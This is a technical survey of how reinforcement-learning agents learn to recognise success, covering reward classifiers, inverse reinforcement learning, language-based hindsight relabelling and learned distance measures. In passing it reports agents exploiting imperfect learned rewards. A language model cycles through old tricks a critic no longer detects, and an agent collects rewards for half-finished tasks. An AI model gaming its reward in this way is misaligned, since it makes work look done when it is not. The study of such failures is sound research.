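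In the failed episodes, the agent usually headed for the right shape and got stuck on the other blocks. This suggests the policy was the weak point, though nobody could measure the reward model's accuracy without a true reward. The examples came from a program that drew each shape in every position and orientation. Bahdanau and colleagues propose that people could label images instead, but labelling 100,000 images is a lot of work for 36 instructions.

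### What should be done and how to do it

A reward model learns *what* an instruction requires, and a policy learns *how* to achieve it. Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues had already built their method around this separation in an earlier workshop paper, *Jointly Learning "What" and "How" from Instructions and Goal-States*. They expected knowledge of what an instruction requires to carry over to new situations better than knowledge of how to achieve it. For example, a red square above a blue circle looks the same whether or not the agent can move the red square.

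To test this, the team made all red squares immovable after training. Success on instructions that mention a red square fell from 98% to 52%, even though almost all of these instructions could still be completed. The team then froze the reward model and trained the policy further on its rewards, with no new examples. Success rose to 69.3%. So the reward model was still useful after the change, although the agent recovered less than half of the lost performance.

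Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019), in *From Language to Goals*, made a stronger case for the same idea with *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward from an expert's behaviour instead of finding good behaviour for a given reward. The answer is never unique. If a robot walks straight to the corner of a grid, the reward for arriving might be 1 or 5, and a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any route. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) therefore calls the problem "inherently ill-posed". According to the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers commonly deal with the ambiguity by adding a further condition to the objective.

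In the *maximum-entropy* version, the condition is that the expert takes a route $\tau$ with probability proportional to $\exp(r(\tau))$, where $r(\tau)$ is the route's return. A route whose return is one point higher is then about 2.7 times as likely. The best reward is the one that makes the expert's actual routes most probable. Fu and colleagues call their method language-conditioned reward learning, or LC-RL, because the reward also takes a command $c$ as input. They update its parameters $\theta$ in the direction

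$$\sum_{s,a}\left(d_E(s,a) - d_\theta(s,a)\right)\nabla_\theta\, r_\theta(o(s),a,c)$$

where $o(s)$ is what the agent sees in state $s$, $d_E(s,a)$ is how often the expert takes action $a$ there, and $d_\theta(s,a)$ is how often the best policy for the current reward does so. For the command "go to the cup", suppose the expert spends 20% of its steps beside the cup and the current best policy only 5%. The difference is $+0.15$, so the update raises the reward for what the agent sees there. If the policy spends too much time beside the sofa, the difference is negative and the reward there falls. The updates stop once the two patterns match.

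Each update requires the best policy for the current reward. Fu and colleagues computed it exactly by training in simulated houses for which they had a full map. The learned reward depends only on the command, the action and what the agent sees, so it can also be used in a house without a map. Unlike AGILE, LC-RL learns from full demonstrations, ten per task.

### Whether rewards transfer better than policies

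There were 76 house layouts and 1,413 tasks, such as going to a cup or moving a pan to the living room. The agent saw images in which every pixel was labelled with its object class, so it did not have to learn to recognise objects from raw pictures. For comparison, Fu and colleagues used cloning, which trains a policy to copy the best action in every state. They also trained a reward network directly on the true reward as an upper limit.

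| Method | Training houses | New tasks in the same houses | New houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning the best policy | 40.3% | 19.6% | 8.5% |
| AGILE | 18.0% | 16.8% | 15.1% |
| GAIL with an exact planner | 66.9% | 49.8% | 28.3% |
| LC-RL | 66.9% | 51.9% | 36.4% |
| Regression on the true reward | 86.1% | 74.1% | 65.7% |

LC-RL did far better than cloning in new houses, but the comparison gave LC-RL an advantage. The cloned policy had to act in an unfamiliar house straight away, whereas a planner that knew the house worked out the best behaviour for LC-RL's reward. Without a map of the house, an agent would have to learn this behaviour by reinforcement learning. AGILE's low score is also hard to interpret, because AGILE had to find its policy by trial and error during training, while LC-RL and this version of GAIL used an exact planner.

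Fu and colleagues tried that too, using DQN, a standard algorithm. In new houses, success with LC-RL's reward dropped from 36.4% to 8.0%, slightly below cloning. Success rose to 14.9% when they added a *shaping* term, an extra reward for moving to states from which the best policy can earn more. Computing this term requires the map again.

DQN did just as badly in the training houses, with 8.0% and 12.9%, so the transfer of the reward was not the main problem here. Part of the difficulty was exploration, because an agent that starts out moving at random almost never reaches the goal. Even with the reward fitted to the true one, DQN reached only 9.2% in new houses without shaping. Shaping raised this to 57.5%, so LC-RL's reward must have had a further weakness. Fu and colleagues think this weakness is noise. Small errors in the reward hardly affect a planner that takes the large reward at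 the goal into account, but they can mislead an agent that has never been there. LC-RL's rewards therefore transferred better than cloned policies only when the agent also had a good way to optimise them.

Zhou and Small (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals*, made the comparison harder by using human-written navigation instructions averaging 29 words. In buildings the agent had not seen before, cloning succeeded 30.0% of the time, AGILE 25.3% and a version of LC-RL without an exact planner 21.6%. That version also processed the instructions with a simpler method than the cloned policy used. With a better method, reward learning reached 30.8%, about the same as cloning, so little remained of the advantage that LC-RL had shown in simulated houses.

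Zhou and Small's own method had a higher success rate, 35.7%. It uses a second network to write an instruction for a given route, which allows hindsight relabelling with language. When the agent could also practise in the new buildings on instructions it had generated there, its success rate rose to 49.1%. This is the strongest evidence here for learning a reward, because a reward lets an agent keep learning in a new place without demonstrations.

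In their experiments, when the generated instructions appeared only among the positive examples, the classifier learned to recognise these instructions and rewarded the agent whatever it did. Success in familiar buildings fell from 44.9% to 42.7%. When the negative examples also included generated instructions, success rose to 50.4%.

### Success as an event

Demonstrations are often harder to get than pictures of the result. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) extended inverse reinforcement learning so that it needs only examples of outcomes. In this method, VICE, success is an event that happens at step $t$ with probability $p_t$, which depends on the state and action. The agent tries to make the event likely and doesn't need to observe for certain that it has happened. A cleaning robot, for example, can only estimate from its sensors whether a room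 is clean.

The designer must also decide when the event should happen. If once is enough, the probability $P_t$ that it happens at step $t$ or later is

$$P_t = p_t + (1-p_t)\,\mathbb{E}[P_{t+1}]$$

If success is required at every step, as in balancing, the probability is $p_t\,\mathbb{E}[P_{t+1}]$ instead. With a chance of 0.2 now and 0.5 later, the first formula gives 0.6 and the second 0.1. The choice affected how accurately a simulated arm threw a block at a target. On average, the block came within 0.25 of the target when succeeding once was enough, and within 0.36 when every step counted.

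VICE learns the event's probability with a classifier that tells the expert's outcomes from the agent's, but this classifier has a special form:

$$D_\theta(s,a) = \frac{p_\theta(s,a)}{p_\theta(s,a) + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the learned part and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the agent's policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. This offers another way to avoid AGILE's problem with false negatives. When the agent's successes become indistinguishable from the expert's, $D_\theta$ should fall to 0.5, and it can do so because $\pi$ has risen to match $p_\theta$. The classifier therefore does not have to learn to label these successes as failures.

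Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a fixed classifier trained to tell successes from the states that a random policy visits. They also compared it with a true reward of 1 inside the goal region. The table gives the average final distance from the goal when the event had to happen at every step.

| Task | Examples of success | Fixed classifier | VICE | True yes/no reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a point through a maze | 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
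| Walking a four-legged robot to a spot | 500 | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pushing an object with a robot arm | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The walking robot started three metres from its goal, so the fixed classifier barely helped it. If a classifier's negatives come only from random behaviour, none of them resemble what a trained agent does, and the agent can exploit this. VICE keeps adding the agent's latest states as negatives. On two of the three tasks it even beat the true reward, probably because its graded probabilities guided the agent before it first reached the goal. But each classifier covered a single task, and none took an instruction as input.

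### Examples of success in 2025 and 2026

Roboticists still train such classifiers, although many now start from pretrained vision-language models. *PAKT* (2026) describes robots that learn four assembly tasks, including inserting a peg and a memory module. A classifier takes images from a camera on the robot's wrist, and the robot gets a reward of 1 when the classifier's output exceeds 0.85. This is AGILE's thresholded reward with a stricter threshold, which should reduce false positives but increase false negatives. Each task has its own classifier because success looks so different from one task to the next.

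Other recent methods change what the reward model learns from. *Dream2Reward* (2026) uses no negative examples. Its model learns from successful demonstrations how the scene should change at each moment, and rewards the robot when the actual change has a similar direction and size. This prevents successes from being used as negatives, but a robot that finds a different route to the goal may score badly. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses only the robot's own attempts, each labelled by whether it eventually succeeded. From these labels, the model learns how likely success is at every point in an attempt. The labels remove the need to guess which attempts failed, but they have to come from another source.

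*Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) draws a related distinction between recognising a successful state and recognising an action likely to lead to one. AGILE's reward model recognises only successful states, so it gives little guidance to an agent that has not yet reached anything like the goal.

Adversarial reward learning is also used to train language models, where an example of success is a question with an expert's answer. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) train a model to answer questions and a critic to distinguish its answers from the expert's. Their update has the same form as LC-RL's, with one term that raises the reward of expert answers and another that lowers the reward of the model's own. They also encountered the same problem as AGILE. As the model's answers approach the expert's, the critic does little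 better than chance and its rewards become noise.

Their solution is to give the critic both answers side by side and allow it to label them a tie. A critic that chooses at random earns 0.5 on average, so they set its reward for a tie slightly higher, between 0.52 and 0.60. On a set of mathematics problems, a small model reached 41.3% with the full method, 38.6% without the tie option and 36.9% without the comparison. Accuracy fell most, to 35.4%, when the critic was no longer given answers from earlier in training, because the model could then cycle through old tricks that the critic could no longer detect.

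On an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine four numbers to make 24, the method scored 54.4%, compared with 57.7% for training with a program that checks the answer and 40.7% for imitating the expert. The gap between the method and training with a checker was larger on the mathematics problems, where a bigger model scored 57.5% with the method and 66.2% with a checker. For poetry, where no checker exists, GPT-5 judged the method's poems better than the expert's in 25% of comparisons.

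In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) deal with false negatives more directly. They count the model's reasoning as a positive example if its final answer agrees with the expert's. On school mathematics problems, this raised a small model's accuracy from 31% to 56%. They describe the method as verifier-free, but when a problem has a single correct answer, comparing the model's answer with the expert's works much like a verifier. The method would be harder to apply to poems or arrangements of blocks, where two good results can look completely different.

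Rewards learned on one set of questions also helped to pick the best of 16 answers to questions from another set, in all 18 combinations the team tried. Training on a learned reward was less reliable. When one model received a reward for every word fragment it produced, it scored 38.4% on the school problems, far below the 70.1% it reached by imitating the expert. Choosing the answer that the same reward scored highest out of 16 still raised accuracy to 55.7%. As with LC-RL in houses without a map, the agent failed to learn from useful information about success that the reward contained.

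## Learning to recognise success from descriptions of what the agent did

AGILE needs examples of every finished task before its agent starts training. Small children instead learn what words mean mostly from remarks about what they are doing, as when a child picks up a cup and a parent says "you've got the cup". Colas and colleagues point out that parents rarely teach language by giving an order and then a reward, and they built IMAGINE to learn from remarks like the parent's. The agent has to use its social partner's descriptions and its own experience to work out which goals exist and how to recognise that it has reached one.

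### Sentences as substitute goals

Hindsight relabelling needs a goal that the agent reached, and a description of what the agent did can serve as that goal. In *ACTRCE*, Chan, Wu and colleagues (2019) tried this in a grid world and in rooms from the shooter game Doom, which the agent sees as raw pixels. In one example, the agent sets out for a piece of armour and ends up at a blue torch. A teacher says "Go to blue torch", and the algorithm stores the episode again with that sentence as its goal and a reward of 1. The sentence applies to every close view of the torch, whereas a goal image would show only one.

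Advice about successes alone was not enough for the agents to learn from, so Chan and colleagues added a teacher who names a goal the agent did not reach. With both kinds of advice, the agents learned tasks they otherwise could not learn, and a small amount of advice was enough for a large improvement. But the teachers are programs that read the game's internal state and give the reward with each sentence, so the agent never learns to judge success itself.

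A goal position can also be recorded at any moment, because a gripper always has coordinates, but at most moments a speaker would have nothing to describe. For much of an episode the gripper just moves through empty space. *Grounding Hindsight Instructions in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2022) therefore relabels only the moments when the robot interacts with an object.

### Silence as a sign of failure

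*Language Grounding through Social Interactions and Curiosity-Driven Multi-Goal Learning* (Lair, Colas and colleagues, 2019) removed the rewards from the partner's feedback. Its agent LE2, the forerunner of IMAGINE, controls a simulated arm that can pick up two sticks and use them to fetch two objects. The partner knows 51 sentences, such as "Grasp the magnetic stick", and after each episode it says every one that came true. The agent starts with no goals and adds each sentence to its list of goals on first hearing it.

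The agent then labels the final state $s_T$ of the episode for every goal on its list. If $\mathcal{D}(s_T)$ is the set of sentences the partner has just uttered and $\mathcal{G}_{\text{known}}$ is the list, the label is

$$r(s_T, g) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } g \in \mathcal{D}(s_T) \\ 0 & \text{if } g \in \mathcal{G}_{\text{known}} \setminus \mathcal{D}(s_T) \end{cases}$$

An agent that knows 20 sentences and hears two of them records two successes and 18 failures. This gives it negative examples without any extra work for the partner, but far too many of them. For some goals in LE2, failures made up 95% of the data, so a classifier that always predicted failure would have been right 95% of the time. Lair and colleagues therefore trained on samples with at least 20% successes.

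For the same reason, they measured the classifier by its *F1 score* instead of its accuracy. The score combines precision $P$, the share of accepted episodes that really were successes, with recall $R$, the share of real successes that the classifier accepts:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

A classifier that always says "no" has a recall of zero and gets no credit.

LE2's classifier is a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote. An agent trained on the true reward reached at most 98% success over the 51 goals. The agent trained with the learned classifier mastered the easier half just as quickly, then fell behind, but eventually mastered almost all of them. It was slower because the classifier was still poor for goals the agent had only just discovered. The classifier's precision and recall looked almost perfect from the start of training when pooled over all goals, but took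 about 80,000 episodes to reach that level when averaged goal by goal. On the one goal for which Lair and colleagues plotted both classifier and policy performance, the policy improved right after the classifier did.

The agent also prefers goals that tend to elicit sentences it has rarely heard from its partner. For instance, trying to grab an object is more likely to lead to a new sentence than moving the hand to the right.

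### A test that works object by object

IMAGINE labels its data in the same way as LE2, but its success test can also handle sentences the partner has never said. The Playground environment has 32 types of object in three colours and 256 achievable goals, all about going somewhere, grasping something or growing something. The partner describes 192 of them and never mentions the other 64, which Colas and colleagues use for evaluation.

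The test looks at each object separately and accepts the scene if at least one object passes:

$$R(s, g) = \mathrm{OR}_i \left[\, \mathrm{NN}(s_i \odot \alpha_g) > 0.5 \,\right]$$

Here $s_i$ lists the features of object $i$ and of the agent's body, along with how much each has changed since the start of the episode. The vector $\alpha_g$ is computed from the goal sentence and contains numbers between 0 and 1. The symbol $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication, so $\alpha_g$ controls how much each feature counts. If the goal is "grow any animal" and the scene holds a pig that has grown, a chair and some water, the network might return 0.93, 0.04 and 0.02. One score is above one half, so the agent counts the goal as achieved. The same network $\mathrm{NN}$ handles every object, so what it learns about a pig listed first also applies to a pig listed third.

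The agent uses this test to compute the reward when it practises a goal, whether or not the partner is around. It also uses the test to pick substitute goals for hindsight relabelling. For each step it draws from memory, the agent runs the test on 40 candidate goals and, half of the time, chooses one that the test accepts, if there is one.

The test is wrong more often on some sentences than on others. In a separate experiment with 50,000 recorded episodes, its F1 score was 0.98 on the sentences the partner uses and 0.64 on the 64 sentences it holds back. A *flat* network, which takes in the whole scene at once, scored 0.60 and 0.22. The supplement does not report false positives and false negatives separately, so a score of 0.64 could mean that about a third of the accepted scenes are failures and the test misses about a third of the successes. It could also mean that the test never accepts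 a failure but misses more than half of the successes, which would be much less dangerous for an agent that trains on the test's results. Some of the errors were unavoidable, since eight of the held-back goals contain the word "flower", which the agent never hears.

### New goals from old words

To invent goals, IMAGINE looks for pairs of known sentences that differ by a single word. "Grasp red lion" and "grow red lion" differ only in the verb, so the agent treats "grasp" and "grow" as interchangeable. It then turns "grasp green tree" into "grow green tree". The rule does not account for grammar or physics. Because "grasp any cat" and "grasp red cat" are both known sentences, it also turns "grasp any blue thing" into "grasp red blue thing".

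The rule produces 136 new sentences when applied to everything the partner says. Of these, 56 are among the held-back goals, and the other 80 count as unachievable. (That makes 41% achievable, though Colas and colleagues give 45%.) Most of the 80 are instructions to grow furniture, food or water. A few are odder, such as "go left top", which a person would understand but which doesn't match the wording in the partner's grammar.

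When the partner doesn't say a sentence, the agent counts that as a failure only if it has heard the sentence from the partner before. If it did the same for sentences it invented, it would record a failure at "grow green tree" after every episode, even when a green tree had grown, and the test would learn to always report failure for that goal.

Practising invented goals raised agents' success rate on the held-back goals from 51% to 76%, measured by the environment's true test of success over ten runs with different random seeds. With a flat network as the policy, invented goals made no difference: the rate was 15% with them and 17% without. This second comparison is weak evidence because the flat policy had hardly any skills to extend. Even on the goals the partner describes, it succeeded only 40% of the time, against 95% for the object-by-object policy.

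### Growing plants and feeding furniture

Most of the improvement probably comes from goals about growing plants. In 48 of the 64 held-back goals listed in the supplement, the agent must grow a plant or, more generally, a "living thing". At first, the agent brings plants food as often as water, which succeeds at most half of the time.

The learned test does better than the policy here. It has learned the word "plant" from sentences about grasping plants, and "grow" from sentences about animals. When Colas and colleagues inspected the vectors $\alpha_g$, they found that for "grow" sentences the test depends mainly on the change in an object's size. It therefore returns 0 for a cactus that has received food, which stays the same size, and 1 for a watered cactus, which gets larger. Practising with these rewards gradually shifts the policy towards watering plants.

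The agent gets some help from its partner. At the start of an episode, the agent announces its goal and the partner places the necessary objects in the scene. When the goal involves a plant, these objects always include water. If the scenes were random, the agent would have fewer chances to find out what works.

Colas and colleagues compare the agent's attempts to grow furniture to a child feeding a doll. A lamp never changes size, so a correct test never rewards these attempts, but the agent cannot drop an impossible goal. It draws half of its goals from the invented ones, so by the end roughly three in ten episodes go to goals it cannot reach. Colas and colleagues suggest choosing goals by learning progress, or training several tests and dropping any sentence for which the tests give conflicting results, but they tried neither.

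They also tested how good the invented goals have to be. An ideal inventor that produced exactly the held-back goals did no better on them than the word-swapping rule, even though it never produced impossible goals such as feeding furniture. Inventing only half as many goals still helped, even with plant goals the agent had not invented. But when they added a random string of words for every unachievable goal, the advantage over agents without invented goals was no longer significant. Agents given only random strings explored more but did not get better at the held-back goals.

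### A partner who says less

In these runs the partner comments on every episode and says everything it is willing to say. No human would do this for tens of thousands of episodes. Colas and colleagues relaxed both assumptions, using five runs per condition, and compared the results with those of an agent that had a full-time partner but invented no goals.

The agent that invented goals did as well as this reference agent when its partner was present in a random 10% of episodes. It did significantly better than the reference when the partner gave the same amount of feedback in the first 10% of episodes. Early descriptions help more, presumably because the agent can spend the rest of training practising with a good test of success.

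In other runs, the partner mentioned only one thing that had happened and one that had not, either after every episode or after half of them. Performance again matched the reference agent. However, these runs do not test whether the agent can infer failure from silence, because the partner names the failure outright. A human partner would forget to mention things. If a partner mentions each true sentence only half of the time, and the agent counts every omission as a failure, half of its real successes are labelled as failures. Leaving aside the rebalancing of the data, the best estimate a classifier can learn for a clear success is then 0.5, which is exactly IMAGINE's threshold. Colas and colleagues did not test partners who forget in this way or who say false things.

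Their agent also has an easier job than a robot with a camera. Its input lists each object's type, colour, size and position, so it never has to find the cactus in an image.

### A partner who says too much

A partner's descriptions can also be too thorough. *A Song of Ice and Fire* studied this in ScienceWorld, a simulated household in which the agent reads and writes text. The agent works in the kitchen, where the researchers care about 14 goals that lead up to freezing and boiling water. Each goal is a phrase such as "a substance called water", and the agent achieves it when the phrase appears word for word in the description of the room. Because a simple text search determines success, the experiment tests only the partner's choice of what to mention.

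The table gives average scores out of 100 over ten runs. The hard goals are those that require the agent to get water first.

| Agent | All 14 goals | Hard goals |
|---|---|---|
| Partner mentions only the relevant goals | 71.9 | 50.5 |
| Partner says nothing | 4.2 | 0.0 |
| Partner mentions everything that is true | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Relevant goals only, but common goals dominate replay | 50.3 | 17.2 |
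| Relevant goals only, with 100 nonsense goals to aim for | 67.7 | 42.0 |
| Relevant goals only, and the agent favours goals of medium difficulty and explores further after each | 87.3 | 76.4 |

The agent with the exhaustive partner discovered about 50,000 goals, many of them about containers inside other containers. The few episodes that mattered were heavily outnumbered, and the agent almost never saw a reward for them. The researchers stopped these runs halfway. Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues (2022) had already warned in *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* that an agent with limited training time can pursue only a fraction of the goals available in such a world.

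IMAGINE's partner is exhaustive only about 192 sentences that its designers thought worth saying, so IMAGINE's reliance on an exhaustive partner need not contradict this. The successful partner in ScienceWorld likewise mentions every relevant goal that the agent achieved. Both agents learned from a partner who completely covers a short list that someone has to write.

The nonsense goals, such as "a substance called" followed by a made-up word, did surprisingly little harm, while random strings were useless for generalisation in IMAGINE. One likely reason is that a success test based on text search never finds a made-up substance, so it never rewards the agent for one, whereas a neural network classifies any string of words as achieved or not. The ScienceWorld scores also measure only goals that the partner describes.

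The scores vary widely between runs, because an agent that happens to reach an easy goal early has a lasting advantage. The silent-partner agent also had a simpler memory than the others, so its low score is not entirely due to the silence.

### Language models that describe and relabel

A language model can describe an episode without designers supplying a list of possible sentences. Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues do this in LMA3, which is set in a text-based kitchen. After each episode, they ask ChatGPT to list up to ten things the agent achieved and the step at which it achieved each one. For each achievement, the agent stores the episode up to that step as a success. Because the descriptions can use any wording and the list stops at ten, a goal's absence from the list no longer means that the agent failed to reach it. The agent therefore has to ask the model separately whether it reached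 a given goal.

*Learning Instruction-Following Policies through Open-Ended Instruction Relabeling with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a small language model in Craftax to read a transcript of an episode and propose instructions that the agent might have been following. To compute rewards, the system turns each step and each instruction into a vector and counts a success when their cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, exceeds a threshold. The agent learned to complete about 10 of the game's 22 standard instructions at least some of the time, compared with fewer than four for the other agents.

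One of those other agents trained on the game's true reward. It succeeded at "wake up" 91% of the time, more often than the relabelling agent, but it mastered few other instructions, so an accurate test was not enough by itself. When the similarity test had a low threshold, the agent learned quickly at first, then stalled because it was collecting rewards for half-finished tasks. Zhang and colleagues also mixed in instructions from hand-written rules, since the model's own instructions were sometimes wrong.

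False descriptions matter more when nothing else checks them. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) relabels failed attempts at web and tool-use tasks with requests that they do satisfy. For example, an agent that compares seven suppliers and picks one just above the price limit has failed, but its work would be a good answer to a request without that limit. One language model writes the new request, and a different one checks that the attempt satisfies it. Together with a filter that discards badly flawed attempts, this check reduced the share of wrong labels from 5.9% to 2.9%. According to the pseudocode, however, a request that narrowly misses the first model's confidence threshold can still enter the training data without the second model checking it. On held-out web tasks, models trained on both successes and relabelled failures did 7.6 to 8.7 percentage points better than models trained on successes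 alone.

Relabelling can leave some attempts as failures. In *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025), it raised the share of successful attempts from half to about two thirds, and the agent still learned what to avoid from the remaining failures.

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to robots. Their training method compares eight attempts at the same instruction. An attempt with reward $R_i$ counts for

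$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu_R}{\sigma_R}$$

where $\mu_R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) If all eight attempts at "put the green container in the bowl" fail, every $\hat{A}_i$ is zero and the robot learns nothing. A vision-language model then watches the video of one failed attempt and describes it, for example as "put the tape in the bowl", and scores all eight attempts on this new instruction. If three of them succeed, they get a value of about 1.29 and the other five get −0.77.

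The robot chose its actions while following the old instruction, so the update has to correct for the change of instruction. The exact correction multiplies one probability ratio per step, and over a long attempt the product shrinks to nearly zero. Its median was about $2 \times 10^{-12}$. Xu and colleagues use only the ratio for the current step, which is slightly biased but usually close to 1.

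On a real robot arm, success at the container task rose from 0% to 56% within 160 attempts, compared with 22% without relabelling. A person still judged whether the robot had carried out the original instruction, so the descriptions supplemented a reliable test. The model can answer "Nothing" if the gripper never touched an object, and "unsure" if it cannot tell whether an attempt succeeded. An "unsure" answer counts as half a success. Learning slowed when Xu and colleagues removed either option. When they shuffled the new instructions between groups of attempts in a simulated kitchen, leaving the attempts and rewards unchanged, success at closing a microwave fell from 94% to 0%.

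## Measuring how close the agent is to a goal state

An agent without a teacher to provide descriptions can pick a state it remembers, or a camera image of one, and try to reach it again. The natural test of success is whether the distance between the agent's current state and the goal is below a threshold. This test needs no labels, but the distance must be small when the agent has nearly succeeded and large when it hasn't.

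### Why pixel distance fails

The simplest way to compare two images is pixel by pixel. Suppose an agent sees a black image of 100 pixels, in which the agent is one white pixel and a drifting cloud is 20 white pixels. If the agent is in the wrong place but the cloud is where it is in the goal image, the current image differs from the goal image in two pixels, the one where the agent is and the one where it should be. If the agent is in the right place but the cloud no longer overlaps its position in the goal image, 40 pixels differ.

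So the success scores 20 times worse than the failure. Any threshold loose enough to accept the success also accepts an agent standing anywhere, as long as the cloud hasn't moved. The distance also can't guide the agent toward the goal, because two pixels differ whether the agent is one pixel away or five.

### Distance in a learned latent space

Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, replaced the pixels with a short vector that a neural network computes from the image. Their method, RIG, trains a variational autoencoder, which consists of an encoder $q$ that compresses an image $s$ into a vector $z$ and a decoder $p$ that reconstructs the image from $z$. Training maximises

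$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid s)}\left[\log p(s \mid z)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(q(z \mid s)\,\|\,p(z)\right)$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstructions. The second keeps the vectors close to a standard normal distribution $p(z)$, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two. With $e(s)$ for the encoder's average output, the reward is the negative distance between the vectors:

$$r(s,g) = -\lVert e(s) - e(g) \rVert$$

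The autoencoder learns from images alone. For most tasks, Nair and colleagues collected 10,000 images with a random policy and later added others from the agent's own practice. Because the autoencoder's vectors roughly follow a known distribution, the agent can draw a new vector at random and practise reaching it. RIG also uses these random vectors as substitute goals in hindsight relabelling, alongside states the agent reached later in the episode.

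A real robot arm trained in this way pushed a puck to within 4.5 cm of its target on average, compared with 14.9 cm for ordinary hindsight relabelling with pixel distance. The two methods differed in more than their rewards, but latent distance also led to faster learning in a simulation where only the reward changed. Images make it easy to vary the number of objects. An agent trained with two pucks could still do the task when there was one or none.

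However, the autoencoder's objective is still about pixels. Reconstructing the 20-pixel cloud improves the first term more than reconstructing the one-pixel agent, so the vector may contain little information about a small object that matters for the goal. The encoder can also return arbitrary vectors for scenes unlike those it was trained on, which is why RIG keeps training it. And because it learns nothing about movement, it may encode two positions on either side of a wall almost identically, even if the path between them is long. DISCERN, which rewards final states that reveal the agent's goal, compares its reward with both pixel and autoencoder distances.

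### Counting the steps between states

Straight-line distance can be a misleading measure of closeness when there are walls. Suppose a corridor runs from A at (1,1) north to B at (1,2), east to C at (2,2) and south to D at (2,1), with a wall between A and D. A and C are both one unit from D in a straight line, but a robot needs three moves to reach D from A and only one from C.

Hartikainen, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, train a network $d_\psi$ to predict the number of steps between two states. The labels come from the agent's own episodes. If the robot is on A at step 2 and on D at step 9, the pair (A, D) gets the label 7. The network minimises

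$$\mathcal{L}(\psi) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(d_\psi(s_i, s_j) - (j - i)\right)^2\right]$$

over pairs of states in which $s_j$ comes after $s_i$ in the same episode. The result is the number of steps the current policy takes, detours included, so the network has to learn from recent episodes.

These labels leave out every attempt that failed. Hartikainen and colleagues describe a choice between two routes to a goal. One takes two steps but often ends in a trap, and the other takes three steps and always works. Every successful episode on the risky route is labeled with a distance of 2, even if only one attempt in a hundred succeeds. An agent that always moves to the state with the smallest distance would therefore take the risky route.

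To address this, they penalize the agent by the distance at every step, so a robot in the trap keeps receiving penalties until the episode ends. This works if the network predicts a large distance from the trap to the goal, but no episode contains a trip between the two, so the prediction is an extrapolation. In simulations without chance events, the penalty also worked better than moving greedily, and the team does not fully understand why.

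With this method, a robot hand with nine joints learned in eight hours, from camera images, to turn a valve by 180 degrees. Ten times during training, a person looked at the final states of several recent episodes and chose the one closest to what they wanted as the goal. The learned distance measured how close the hand was to that goal. Choosing goals this way is far less work than labelling thousands of examples of success.

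Venkattaramanujam, Crawford and colleagues (2019), in *Self-supervised Learning of Distance Functions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, use the number of steps as the success test itself. Their distance averages the trip there and the trip back:

$$d^\pi(s_i, s_j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, m(s_j \mid s_i) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, m(s_i \mid s_j)$$

Here $m(s_j \mid s_i)$ is the expected number of steps until the agent first reaches $s_j$ from $s_i$. A network embeds the states so that distances between vectors approximate $d^\pi$, and the agent succeeds when the distance to its goal falls below $\epsilon$. When the goals were positions, agents using this test reached about as many goals as agents using a hand-written distance.

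But the test gets easier as the agent gets better. Suppose $\epsilon$ is five steps. An agent that needs 20 steps to cross a metre must come within 25 cm of its goal to pass. Once it can cross a metre in five steps, it passes from a metre away. The episode ends there, so the agent never practises the last metre. Venkattaramanujam and colleagues call this the expanding $\epsilon$-sphere. They avoid most of this effect by having the agent move at random for some steps after each episode and learning the distance only from those steps, because random movement does not become more skilful.

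### The Laplacian of the transition graph

Another approach treats the states as points in a graph and joins two points if the agent can move between them. The *Laplacian* of this graph is the matrix $L = D - A$, where $A$ records which states are connected and $D$ records how many connections each state has. Its eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues assign similar numbers to connected states, so they can serve as coordinates that place two states far apart when the agent must take a long path around a wall to get from one to the other.

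Computing eigenvectors directly is impractical when there are very many states. Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2018), in *The Laplacian in RL*, therefore train a network to output $d$ coordinates $f_1, \dots, f_d$ for each state and minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{d}\left(f_k(u) - f_k(v)\right)^2\right]$$

where $v$ is the state that follows $u$. This pulls neighbouring states together. On its own it would give every state the same coordinates, so a penalty keeps the coordinates spread out and different from one another. The reward is again the negative distance to the goal.

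The first informative eigenvector of the four-square corridor gives A, B, C and D the coordinates 0.65, 0.27, −0.27 and −0.65.

| Square | Straight-line distance to D | Steps to D | Laplacian distance to D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 3 | 1.31 |
| B | 1.41 | 2 | 0.92 |
| C | 1.00 | 1 | 0.38 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Laplacian distance puts the squares in the right order, but the last move, from C to D, gains only 0.38, compared with 0.54 for the move from B to C. Wu and colleagues also found the signal too weak near the goal, so they averaged it with a plain reward for reaching the goal. In mazes with walls, this mixture worked better than the plain reward alone or a mixture of the plain reward and straight-line distance.

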